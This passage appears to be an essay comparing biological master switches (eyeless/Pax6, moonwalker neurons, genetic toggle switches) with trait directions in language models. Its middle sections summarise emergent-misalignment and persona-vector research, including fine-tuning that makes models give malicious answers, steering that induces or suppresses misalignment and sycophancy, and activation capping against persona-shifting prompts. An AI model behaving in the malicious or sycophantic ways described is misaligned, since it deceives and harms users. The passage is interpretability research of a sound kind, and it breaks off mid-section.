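Halder and colleagues proposed a cascade to explain how one gene could have such a large effect. *Eyeless* becomes active first and switches on other regulatory genes, including *sine oculis*. Those genes influence genes that cells use to signal to their neighbors. The cascade ends with the genes for the eye's working parts, such as rhodopsin, the protein that absorbs light. *Eyeless* might also act again at later steps. Gehring later called the gene a "master switch" that starts a cascade of at least 2,000 genes.

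That number probably comes from the estimate of more than 2,500 genes in the 1995 paper, which multiplied two figures. The first was the share of genes active in the developing eye. Researchers had inserted a marker gene at random places in the genomes of many flies, and in about 15% of the resulting strains the marker was active in the part of the eye disc where eye cells were forming. Halder and colleagues had this figure from a personal communication. The second was the total number of genes in a fly, which they put at 17,000 by extrapolating from a stretch of DNA that contained about one gene every 7,000 base pairs. The calculation was therefore:

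0.15 × 17,000 = 2,550

This is an estimate of how many genes are active in the developing eye. It does not show that the eye needs all of them, and it does not support the claim that *eyeless* controls them all. For example, the 2,550 could include a gene that every cell uses to get energy from sugar, which a leg disc would switch on without *eyeless*.

A better test would be to switch on *eyeless* in leg discs and measure which genes change their activity. Gehring's group had begun to do this with DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. His colleague Lydia Michaut checked six genes that seemed to respond to *eyeless*, directly or indirectly, and found that all six are active early in normal eye development. Experiments in flies, in yeast and in the test tube also gave good evidence for one of the first steps in the cascade, in which the Eyeless protein binds to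 DNA within *sine oculis* and activates that gene. These results support the idea of a cascade, but they don't support the figure of 2,000.

### What "master" adds to "sufficient"

Calling *eyeless* sufficient describes only the outcome of an experiment. The word "master" adds the claim that, in normal development, the gene acts at the top and the rest of the program depends on it.

Gehring's group later helped discover a second *Pax6* gene in flies, *twin of eyeless*, which becomes active earlier than *eyeless* and directly switches it on. *Twin of eyeless* also acts directly on *sine oculis*, which in turn stimulates *eyeless*. Gehring wrote that the pathway is "by no means linear but rather a complex genetic network". Because other genes regulate *eyeless*, it is not a master regulator by Ohno's definition.

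Gehring nevertheless kept the word "master". *Twin of eyeless* starts the eye program by acting through *eyeless*, so a defender of the master-gene view can argue that the decision to build an eye takes effect at *eyeless*. The lateral giant has a similar role in the tail-flip, although other neurons drive the lateral giant.

A gene's ability to induce an eye does not show that it is at the top of the hierarchy, because lower genes in this network can also activate higher ones. If *sine oculis* stimulates *eyeless*, switching on the lower gene might start the program by activating the higher one, and several genes besides *eyeless* can in fact induce eyes. *When everything is a master regulator, nothing is* (2025) therefore proposes two separate requirements for a master regulator. The transcription factor must be at the top of the hierarchy that specifies a cell type, and it must be sufficient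 to drive that cell type's pattern of gene activity.

Shaw, Barr and Üren (2024), in *The PAX Genes*, describe a master regulator as a gene that is highly active in the relevant tissue, promotes its own activity, binds near the genes that the tissue uses, and suppresses genes that belong to other tissues. It does not have to be at the top of the regulatory hierarchy. They note that other transcription factors regulate the *PAX* genes and still call these genes master regulators. *Pax6* meets several of the criteria, since in mice it sustains its own activity and binds near genes critical for the lens. But a gene could meet all of them by maintaining a tissue's identity after something else had established it.

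## The case that one direction in a language model is the trait it controls

A gene or neuron can be identified before anyone knows what it does, but a trait direction is harder to single out because a model's activation space contains infinitely many directions. Researchers pick one by measuring the model's activations while it shows the trait, so the direction is linked to the trait before anyone steers with it. The moonwalker neurons, by contrast, had not been linked to backward walking before a screen of thousands of fly lines identified them. If a direction computed from a model's activations during a trait also controls that trait, it is natural to suppose that the direction is the model's own representation of it.

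The *linear representation hypothesis* supports this reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes it as the proposal that neural networks encode concepts in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes. In the simplest case, each concept has its own line, and an activation vector's position along that line gives the concept's strength. One vector can then represent many concepts at once, as the sum of a step along each line.

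Even if the hypothesis is correct, sycophancy might not be one of the concepts that has its own direction. A model could have one direction for giving way on facts and another for flattery, but none for sycophancy as a whole.

### How researchers extract a direction

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the extraction for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas. They start with one prompt that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. Combining 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the prompt gives 100 responses per persona. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard responses that fail on either score.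 The direction v is again a difference of averages, taken at one layer over the remaining responses.

Suppose the activations had only three entries, with an average of (5, 2, 7) for sycophantic responses and (2, 2, 3) for the others. Subtracting gives v = (3, 0, 4). The middle entry is 0 because its average is the same in both groups, as it might be if it reflected the topic of the questions. But v also includes any other difference between the groups. If the sycophantic responses were also more cheerful, v would include some cheerfulness.

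*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for behavioral styles from a model's final responses and from written rationales for the same behavior. The directions from responses were more likely than those from rationales to bring in unrelated qualities, such as dismissiveness and low engagement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a stricter contrast. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

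A direction also belongs to a particular layer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a 2026 audit that reuses the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, steers sycophancy at layer 20 and hallucination at layer 16 of the same small Qwen model. Whether two behaviors appear to share one direction can depend on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the direction for agreeing with false claims to the direction for agreeing with true ones. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25.

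### An argument in four premises

Much of the evidence for unified features comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A unified feature would explain the spread. If the model has a variable for something like "malicious character", and training on bad code raises it, every behavior that depends on the variable should change.

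Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a variable. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on flawed code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the copies with the original using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a set of 2.1 million. They measured which features had become more active on 44 test questions, steered the model with the 1,000 that had increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

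The strongest of the ten features was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character would be likely to give it. The model then also shows the character's other behavior.

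The general argument for a unified feature has four premises:

1. Adding the direction strengthens the trait, and removing or reversing it weakens the trait.
2. The same direction changes many different expressions of the trait.
3. Separately trained models arrive at similar directions.
4. Activity along the direction predicts behavior when nobody is steering.

Premises 1 and 4 correspond roughly to Kupfermann and Weiss's test, which requires activation, removal and recording. A unified feature would explain all four premises. But a premise counts against the trigger view only if a trigger containing none of the trait would be unlikely to produce the same result.

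### Turning the trait up and down

Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misaligned by adding the toxic persona feature, and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies by subtracting it. In both cases they limited the strength of the change so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four openly available models. They chose about 30 candidate features per model by what each seemed to represent, and about a fifth of these produced misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with features drawn at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. The highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for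 the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen ones. So the effect depends on which feature the researchers use, although most of the chosen features had little effect.

A trigger would also work in both directions, as a light switch does. It could also produce the gradual effect that one would expect from a unified feature, a variable that represents how strong a trait is. When Nadaf added a persona direction to Qwen 2.5 14B in increasing amounts, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random vector of equal size had no effect. These percentages count the answers that a judge model classed as misaligned, so they don't measure how misaligned each answer was. If each question had its own threshold, and the answer switched completely from aligned to misaligned once the steering exceeded it, the percentage would rise just as smoothly.

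Removal is a better test, because all expressions of the trait should disappear if they depend on one feature. Nadaf removed the persona subspace, a small set of directions, from a model that had already become misaligned. This eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, while removing a random subspace eliminated almost none. The remaining misalignment may not depend on the persona subspace, or the removal may have been too weak.

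Removing the same subspace throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed a misalignment feature or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also reports that when Chen and colleagues penalized a trait direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

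A direction that can produce a trait may not reliably suppress it. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in models fine-tuned on different subjects, though another strong feature in Gemma 2 reduced it to about 1%. For sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues used directions for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which were nearly perpendicular to their sycophancy direction. On average, these had 68% of the sycophancy direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Directions for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. The direction that researchers extract for a trait is therefore not the only one that can control it. The same problem arises when different vectors have indistinguishable effects on the output.

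### One direction and many expressions

Wang and colleagues asked a model 44 questions, ranging from requests for health advice to what it would do as ruler of the world. A single feature raised the rate of malicious answers across the set. A feature that represented only a narrow habit, such as recommending crimes, would be unlikely to do this.

But a trigger can have equally broad effects. The *eyeless* gene starts the production of lenses, pigment cells and light-sensing cells, and biologists don't infer from this that it contains a description of each. If a model had a program for playing a villain, anything that started it would change the model's answers about money, politics and medicine together.

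The toxic persona feature becomes active both when the model processes a villain's words and when it produces similar words itself. A bare trigger might seem to lack this property. A light switch, for example, does not move when someone looks at the lamp. If the model uses the same variable to recognize a character and to act like one, that variable seems to contain information about the character.

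For a language model, however, reading and writing are closely related. The model is first trained to predict the next token, and predicting the next words in a villain's speech requires much of the same computation as writing them. A trigger for the villain program would therefore be active in both cases. The feature's activity on such text shows when the model uses it, but not how much of the villain's character the feature contains.

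The details of the behavior give better evidence, because if a direction merely started a program, different directions that started it should produce the same result. Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of misalignment. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Vetter and colleagues compared three strong features in Gemma 2 on the same question. One produced declarations of world domination, a second produced strict views on gender roles, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization.

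These results suggest that the features affect how the model misbehaves as well as whether it does. But they make it harder to claim that misalignment is a single trait. Wang and colleagues found that none of their fine-tuned models matched the pattern of misbehavior produced by any single feature. The models looked more like mixtures, and those trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features. A defender of the unified view could instead claim that "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice" are each a single trait, and that "misalignment" is a name for several such traits.

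Sycophancy may not correspond to a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praising the user had a similarity below 0.2 with both directions for agreement at every layer, and that they could increase praise with little effect on agreement. The factual and opinion directions that Baez and colleagues extracted had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, using the two directions separately lowered the rate of opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined direction. So the number of features behind a trait can differ between models, and a direction extracted from a mixture of examples may be an average of several directions.

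### Similar directions in separately trained models

If directions were accidents of a particular training run, separate runs should produce different ones. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made this easier to study by producing emergent misalignment in small models with *low-rank adapters*. An adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. In the simplest case, rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors, a and b. If W is the original weight matrix and x is its input, the output becomes:

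Wx + (a·x) b

For any input, the adapter can only add a multiple of b. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, this amounts to steering with b, except that training chose the direction and the input sets the coefficient. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group found that a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Across their experiments, models with 14 billion parameters reached 40% misaligned answers while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

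Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then extracted a direction from one such model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the direction made the original model misaligned. Ablating it from many other misaligned models, which had been fine-tuned separately, made them more aligned. But the same method gave directions for specific kinds of misalignment, and different rank-1 adapters within one model seemed to specialize in different kinds.

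Nadaf tested the convergence independently on three models that Turner's group had published, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. After Nadaf subtracted the change common to fine-tuning in general, the models' activation shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index where random adapters scored 0.11, a match much too close to be chance.

These models were not fully independent, however, since all three started from Qwen 2.5 14B. If that model already had a trigger for bad behavior, each fine-tuning run could have activated it. Similarly, the *Pax6* genes of flies and mice are alike because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor, and this similarity does not show whether the gene contains a plan for an eye or only starts its development.

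There is good evidence that such directions exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B's original training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they pointed mostly in other directions, but the component they shared may have been enough to steer the model.

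Inheritance would also help explain why training on bad examples so often produces general misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, describes general misalignment as the solution that training reaches easily. Wang and colleagues obtained emergent misalignment even from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and no examples of what to write. They took this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks that the original model had learned well. It suggests that such tasks use computations shared across subjects, but it compared only six tasks.

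The broad solution would be easy to learn whether an existing variable represents malice or merely starts a malicious program. Either way, changing one variable that already affects many answers takes less training than building a new circuit that causes misbehavior only on medical questions.

Whether training converges on the same direction also depends on how researchers fine-tune the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code in two ways. With low-rank adapters, the model moved toward the persona direction and gave 3.4% misaligned answers. When they retrained all the weights on the same data, it moved slightly away from the direction and gave 0.3%. Misalignment was therefore nearly absent when the model did not move toward the direction, as one would expect if the direction is important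 to the behavior.

Models from different companies provide a more independent comparison. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role. In each model, they found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. They compared where the roles fell along that direction, because the same coordinate can mean different things in different models and the directions themselves can't be compared. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

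Roles like evaluator and consultant, which are close to the models' normal behavior, were at one end of the main direction Lu and colleagues found, and bards and ghosts were at the other. They defined an *Assistant Axis* as the average activation in the default assistant role minus the average over the other roles, and it closely aligned with the main direction. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace, and strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose. The next most important directions were less similar across models, and by the third direction, Gemma had little in common with the other two models.

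So the distinction between assistant and non-assistant roles does not come from one company's training run. It could still come from something the models share, such as training on human text that includes characters like consultants and ghosts. A model that learned to play all these roles would need some way to switch between them.

### Activity that predicts behavior

Recording a direction's natural activity helps test whether it has a role in the model's ordinary behavior or matters only when an experimenter adds a large vector. In the fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues examined, the activity of the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share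 of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The model may have already acquired some of the trait, and the test was too coarse to show it. The result would look the same if the direction were a trigger still below its threshold. The input to a crayfish's lateral giant neuron can rise without producing a tail-flip. A researcher who recorded the cell's voltage could tell that a flip had become more likely, but the recording would not show that the cell contains the movement.

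A feature's activity does not reliably indicate how much control it has. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed during fine-tuning and how strongly it steered the model, and some directions can be read from a model's activations without controlling its behavior at all. A probe can also predict accurately by combining two separate signals into one score, so its success does not show that the model combines them. In Llama, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were nearly perpendicular, yet a single probe that Baez and colleagues trained on both kinds of example scored 0.92 on each, as well as or slightly better than the specialized probes.

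Lu and colleagues followed the Assistant Axis through whole conversations. During coding and writing tasks the models stayed near the assistant end. In conversations about emotional problems, or about the model's own nature, they drifted away from it without any steering. To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which sets a minimum t for the component along the axis:

h' = h − min(h·u − t, 0) u

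Here u is the unit vector toward the assistant end. If t is 5 and the component h·u is 7, nothing changes. If the component falls to 2, the formula adds 3u to restore it to 5. Capping at several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The cap only returns the component to a value that is normal for the model, so this result is better evidence about the component's ordinary role than steering with an unusually large vector.

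The axis still predicted behavior only partly. After a model had played a role in one turn, its position along the axis correlated with how often it answered harmful questions in the next turn, at between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. Activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but activations far from it could produce quite different characters. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. A supporter of the trigger view can say that the axis releases the model from its default role and that the details of the new role are represented elsewhere. A defender of unified features can reply that the axis represents only how assistant-like the model is, and that a demon's malice has its own direction.

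## The view that a control point triggers a program it does not contain

The tail-flips, the extra eyes and the steered language models are all compatible with the trigger view, because starting a program doesn't show where its details are.

On this view, changing the rest of the system while keeping the control point should change the behavior, because the details lie outside the control point. If the control point contained the details, they should stay the same.

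### A switch made of two modules

A small mathematical model shows that a trigger of this kind is possible. It has two modules, with activities x and y, and each module inhibits the other:

dx/dt = −x + 4/(1 + y²) + u

dy/dt = −y + 4/(1 + x²)

The left side of each equation is the rate at which an activity changes. Each activity decays in proportion to its own level. Each module also receives a drive of up to 4, which shrinks as the other module becomes more active. The term u is a push that an experimenter applies to x.

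Without a push, the system is at rest when x(1 + y²) = 4 and y(1 + x²) = 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (x − y)(1 − xy) = 0, so either xy = 1 or x = y. If xy = 1, then x + y = 4, and the solutions are (3.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 3.73). Both states are stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small disturbance. If x = y, both activities are about 1.38. That state is unstable, and the slightest difference between x and y grows until one module suppresses the other.

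Suppose the system starts at (0.27, 3.73), with y dominant. A sustained push of u = 0.20 raises x only to about 0.65, and the system returns to where it started when the push ends. A sustained push of 0.25 makes x overtake y, and the system settles at (3.73, 0.27) when the push ends. The threshold between the two outcomes is about 0.225.

Researchers could not predict this from the effects of small pushes. A very small push raises x by about 1.33 times its own size, so a researcher who extrapolated from this would expect a push of 0.25 to raise x by 0.33. It actually raises x by about 3.8, and most of that increase remains after the push ends. A push ten times as strong would leave the system in exactly the same final state.

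The switch produces a behavior if x drives five muscles, each with an activity equal to x times a fixed weight. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 2, flipping the switch gives activities of 3.73, 1.87, 0, 0 and 7.46. If the weights are instead 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, the same push gives 0, 0, 3.73, 7.46 and 1.87, so different muscles are most active. The threshold and the stable states stay the same because the muscles don't affect x or y. A researcher could therefore measure everything about the two modules and still be unable to predict the movement.

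The model proves only that a part can control a behavior without containing the details of that behavior. Experiments are needed to find out whether neurons, genes and trait directions work this way.

### A toggle switch in bacteria

In *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) built a switch of this kind from two genes. Each gene codes for a repressor protein that shuts off the other. Their equations have the same form as the model above, with adjustable production rates in place of the 4s and adjustable exponents in place of the 2s.

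Gardner and colleagues found that mutual inhibition produces two stable states only if the production rates are balanced and at least one exponent is greater than 1. An exponent above 1 means that repression increases more steeply than the amount of repressor, as it can when several repressor molecules bind together. If both exponents in the model above were 1, subtracting the equations would leave x = y as the only solution, so the switch would have just one state.

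To make the state visible, Gardner and colleagues linked one of the repressor genes to a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The chemical IPTG disables the other repressor, so it turns the glow on. After six hours of IPTG, the researchers removed it and followed the bacteria for another 22 hours. Bacteria with one version of the toggle kept glowing for all of that time, while cells from the same culture that had received no IPTG stayed dark. Heating switched glowing cells off in 35 minutes or less. Five of the six versions of the toggle could stay in either state. The sixth went dark once the IPTG was gone, probably because its two sides were out of balance.

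The researchers also grew cells in 13 concentrations of IPTG and compared the toggle with an ordinary circuit that responds to the same chemical. In the ordinary circuit, the glow increased smoothly with concentration. The toggle followed the same curve up to a threshold and then jumped to full brightness. The circuit therefore determined whether IPTG produced only a gradual change or a sudden jump.

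Near the threshold, the culture contained both bright and dark cells, because random fluctuations carried only some cells over it. An average over the whole culture would have shown a moderate glow that few cells had.

The instructions for making the green fluorescent protein are in its gene, not in IPTG. If the researchers had put a different gene in its place, the same dose of IPTG would have started production of a different protein.

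### Cell types as stable states

A real cell has thousands of genes that regulate one another, and a network of that size may have many stable states. An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system moves toward from nearby starting points. In 1969 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that the cell types of an animal are attractors of its gene network. If he was right, a fibroblast and a muscle cell contain the same network in different stable states, and switching on MyoD pushes the network from the fibroblast state to the muscle state.

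Huang (2008) describes these states as "preprogrammed", meaning that they result from the way the genes constrain one another. He uses the idea to explain why attempts to turn specialized cells back into stem cells rarely succeed, yet reliably produce the whole complex state of a stem cell when they do. This makes sense if the intervention seldom pushes a cell out of its old attractor, but the network itself completes the change in any cell that gets far enough.

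An experiment published in 2005 tested the idea by tracking the activity of 2,773 genes in cells that were becoming neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The cells converged on the neutrophil pattern of gene activity from different directions. This convergence would be expected if the pattern is a stable state of the network, but surprising if each route had to specify the pattern in full.

An abstract in *Physics of Transcriptional Regulatory Networks*, from a meeting of the American Physical Society, applies the attractor idea to cells that choose between two fates. The immature cell's state first becomes unstable, which leaves the cell at a "watershed" where chance or a small disturbance can send it either way. In the two-module model, the watershed is the state where x and y are both 1.38. From there, the slightest push on x has an effect that requires a push of about 0.225 from the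 stable state. So how strong a trigger must be also depends on the rest of the system.

### A mouse gene in a fly

The most direct test of the trigger view is to move a control point into a different system. Halder and colleagues did this with *Pax6*, the mouse version of *eyeless*. They switched it on in the same strain of flies that had grown eyes on their legs and wings in response to the fly gene. The mouse gene also produced extra eyes, but they were the compound eyes of a fly rather than the single-lens eyes of a mouse. A close-up of one on a leg shows rows of facets with bristles between them.

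Gehring explained that the experiment had replaced only the master switch, while the other 2,000 or so genes for building the eye belonged to the fly. In the reverse experiment, his group injected RNA copies of the fly genes into two-cell frog embryos and obtained frog eye structures.

The argument for the trigger view is based on the finding that mouse *Pax6* produced a fly eye when moved into a fly. If the gene contained the plan of a mouse eye, the result should have had at least some features of a mouse eye. Whatever makes a mouse eye different from a fly eye must therefore lie outside the gene.

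Gehring's group also found that *Pax6* genes from several other animals, including a squid and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, could produce extra eyes in flies. Those results were still unpublished when he described them. The worm has no eyes, so an animal can evidently keep a working copy of the switch when it no longer builds the organ.

These experiments leave open the possibility that the gene contributes more to the eye than starting it. The mouse and fly proteins are nearly identical in the regions that bind DNA, so replacing one with the other changes little, and the gene might still contain something that all eyes share. Gehring saw no functional reason why *Pax6* in particular should control eyes. A transcription factor can regulate any gene that has the right DNA sequence nearby, so he attributed the connection to common ancestry.

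There is also evidence that the activity of these genes does not always trigger eye formation. *Retinal Expression of the Drosophila eyes absent Gene* (Weasner, Weasner and colleagues, 2016) lists five core genes of the network that determines the fly's retina, including *eyeless*, *twin of eyeless* and *sine oculis*, and reports that animals also use the network's core members to form muscles, the skeleton, the nose, the ear, the pancreas and the kidney. *Eyeless/Pax6 initiates eye formation non-autonomously from the peripodial epithelium* (Baker, Weasner and colleagues) reports that *eyeless* also controls the growth of the entire disc that gives rise to the fly's eye and antenna.

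Reuse would explain why the eyeless worm has kept its *Pax6* gene. In blind cave animals, the gene for rhodopsin decays quickly because detecting light is its only function. *Pax6* also helps build the brain and the organs of smell, so an animal that lives in the dark still needs it.

But reuse is also a problem for the simplest version of the trigger view, in which a signal starts a finished eye program. Weasner and colleagues point out that the genes in this network seem to interact differently at different times and in different parts of the developing eye. The program that *eyeless* starts may be less like a fixed sequence and more like a process whose steps depend on what the surrounding cells are doing.

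### The same neurons in a maggot and a fly

A fruit fly goes through a natural version of the transplant experiment. The larva has no legs and crawls by contracting its body-wall muscles in waves, which run from tail to head when it moves forward and from head to tail when it moves backward. The adult walks on six legs.

Carreira-Rosario, Zarin and colleagues (2018), in *MDN brain descending neurons coordinately activate backward and inhibit forward locomotion*, found four neurons in the larva's brain that make it crawl backward. Activating only two of them was enough. Silencing the neurons made larvae less likely to back away from a poke on the head. The researchers named the cells "mooncrawler" neurons, after the adult's moonwalker neurons.

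A 0.3-second pulse of light was enough to start a backward wave that lasted several seconds. This also worked in a nervous system removed from the larva. The neurons therefore don't need to direct each stage of the wave as it moves along the body.

To find out what happens to these neurons in the adult, Carreira-Rosario and colleagues permanently marked them in young larvae and gave them a light-sensitive channel. They selected larvae that crawled backward under the light, and all 20 adults they tested also walked backward under it. The researchers successfully stained the nervous systems of five of these adults. The moonwalker neurons were the only cells marked in all five, though each adult also had a few other marked cells.

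A second genetic method gave a similar result. Eight of ten adult flies walked backward in response to light, and only those eight had the channel in cells that matched the moonwalker neurons.

If the larval and adult neurons are the same cells, as these results suggest, one control point starts two very different movements during the animal's life. The larva crawls using motor neurons in its abdomen, and the adult walks using motor neurons in its thorax, where the legs attach, so most or all of the motor neurons differ. The mooncrawler neurons can hardly contain the details of both movements unless they change a great deal themselves.

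The neurons do change to some extent. They lose many of their branches in the brain in the pupa, and Carreira-Rosario and colleagues don't know how much of the larval circuit survives into the adult. The neurons themselves might make new connections that explain some of the difference between crawling and walking. Both movements also go backward, so someone who thinks the neurons represent "backward" can point to that similarity.

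### How much information a switch can supply

The philosophers of biology Kenneth Waters (2007) and James Woodward (2010) used the idea of *causal specificity* to try to measure how much a cause determines about its effect. A cause is highly specific if setting it in many different ways produces many different effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific because each position selects a different station. The power button is necessary for hearing any station but isn't specific, because it doesn't select among them. Waters argued that DNA is a specific cause of the RNA copied from it, because changing the DNA's sequence changes the RNA's sequence in a corresponding way.

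Griffiths and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring specificity as the *mutual information* between a cause C and an effect E, when an experimenter sets the value of the cause:

I(C; E) = Σ p(c) p(e|c) log₂[p(e|c)/p(e)]

Here p(c) is how often the experimenter chooses the setting c, p(e|c) is the probability of the effect e under that setting, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The sum covers every combination of c and e. The result, in bits, measures how much knowing the setting of the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect.

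Suppose an experimenter turns a switch on half the time, and a program runs whenever the switch is on and never when it is off. The mutual information between the switch's setting and whether the program runs is 1 bit. If the program runs in only 80% of the cases when the switch is on, the mutual information falls to 0.61 bits. A switch with two settings can never carry more than 1 bit, however complicated the program is, whereas a list of which of 2,000 genes are active could require up to 2,000 bits.

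The figure depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. If the switch is on a tenth of the time, even a perfectly reliable one supplies just 0.47 bits. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged that specificity isn't well defined without a probability for each setting.

The information a trigger supplies also depends on which alternatives the experimenter considers. Suppose researchers choose equally often among leaving a fly's antennal tissue alone, switching on *eyeless* and switching on *Antennapedia*. If the results are always an antenna, an eye and a leg, respectively, the choice supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Much of the information about which organ develops is in the choice between triggers, which an experiment on one trigger alone can't measure.

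Biologists draw a related distinction between *permissive* causes, which allow a process to go ahead when the cells already have its instructions, and *instructive* causes, which determine what the process produces. Brett Calcott tried to define the distinction with measures based on information. In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) objected that Calcott had relied too heavily on one aspect of Woodward's idea, and that one of his new measures partly repeated what Woodward's account already covered. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber (2017) argued that the attempt to single out genetic causes as especially specific could meet the challenges that developmental processes raise. These disagreements over which measure best captures the biological distinction don't affect the one-bit limit, which follows from the definition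 of mutual information.

But the limit doesn't show that a two-state control point lacks the program it triggers. A music disc is either in the player or out of it, so its position supplies at most 1 bit about whether the music plays, even though the disc contains the music. To tell a disc from a power button, one has to change what is on the disc or move it to a different player. The mouse gene was more like a power button, because when researchers moved it into a fly, the fly's cells determined what kind of eye formed.

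### Connections and dials

Comparing a control point to a power button can also understate what it contributes. In the two-module model, changing the five weights changed the behavior, and those weights were counted as part of the program. But if x were a neuron, the weights could be the strengths of its own outgoing connections, and a critic could then say that the control point contained the behavior.

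Carreira-Rosario and colleagues traced the mooncrawler neurons' connections with electron microscopy and found that they excite A18b cells, which are active during backward crawling but not forward crawling. The mooncrawler neurons also excite the Pair1 neurons, which inhibit cells that drive forward crawling. When the researchers silenced Pair1, activating the mooncrawler neurons was less effective at producing backward crawling. The mooncrawler neurons' connections therefore allow them to start backward crawling and suppress forward crawling. If the same cells were connected to the forward circuit instead, they would control a different movement.

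These connections contain information about which way the larva goes, but much less about how it moves. The mooncrawler neurons contact A18b only in the first segment of the abdomen, yet the wave of A18b activity continues through the segments behind it. The timing of the wave and the order in which the muscles contract must therefore depend on other circuits. This fits a moderate version of the trigger view, in which a control point's connections select a program without containing its details.

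Other control points act more like dials. The crayfish fiber CM 4 moved the legs, swimmerets, abdomen and claws in different combinations as Atwood and Wiersma increased its firing rate. Their experiment distinguished five outcomes, including silence, so the rate could supply up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That is more than a two-state switch can supply, but far less than is needed to describe how each muscle moves.

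### A threshold in language models

A single neuron can also have a threshold effect in a language model. Here, a *neuron* is a unit within one layer that adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so making it more active amounts to steering with that vector. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) increased the activity of individual neurons to find the point at which each one changed the model's behavior and the point at which the output became incoherent.

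Liu measured the strength of an intervention by how closely the model's activation vector aligned with the neuron's vector. If the two are perpendicular at first, and the added vector is g times as long as the original activation, their cosine similarity becomes:

g/√(1 + g²)

For example, an added vector 0.31 times as long as the activation gives a similarity of about 0.30.

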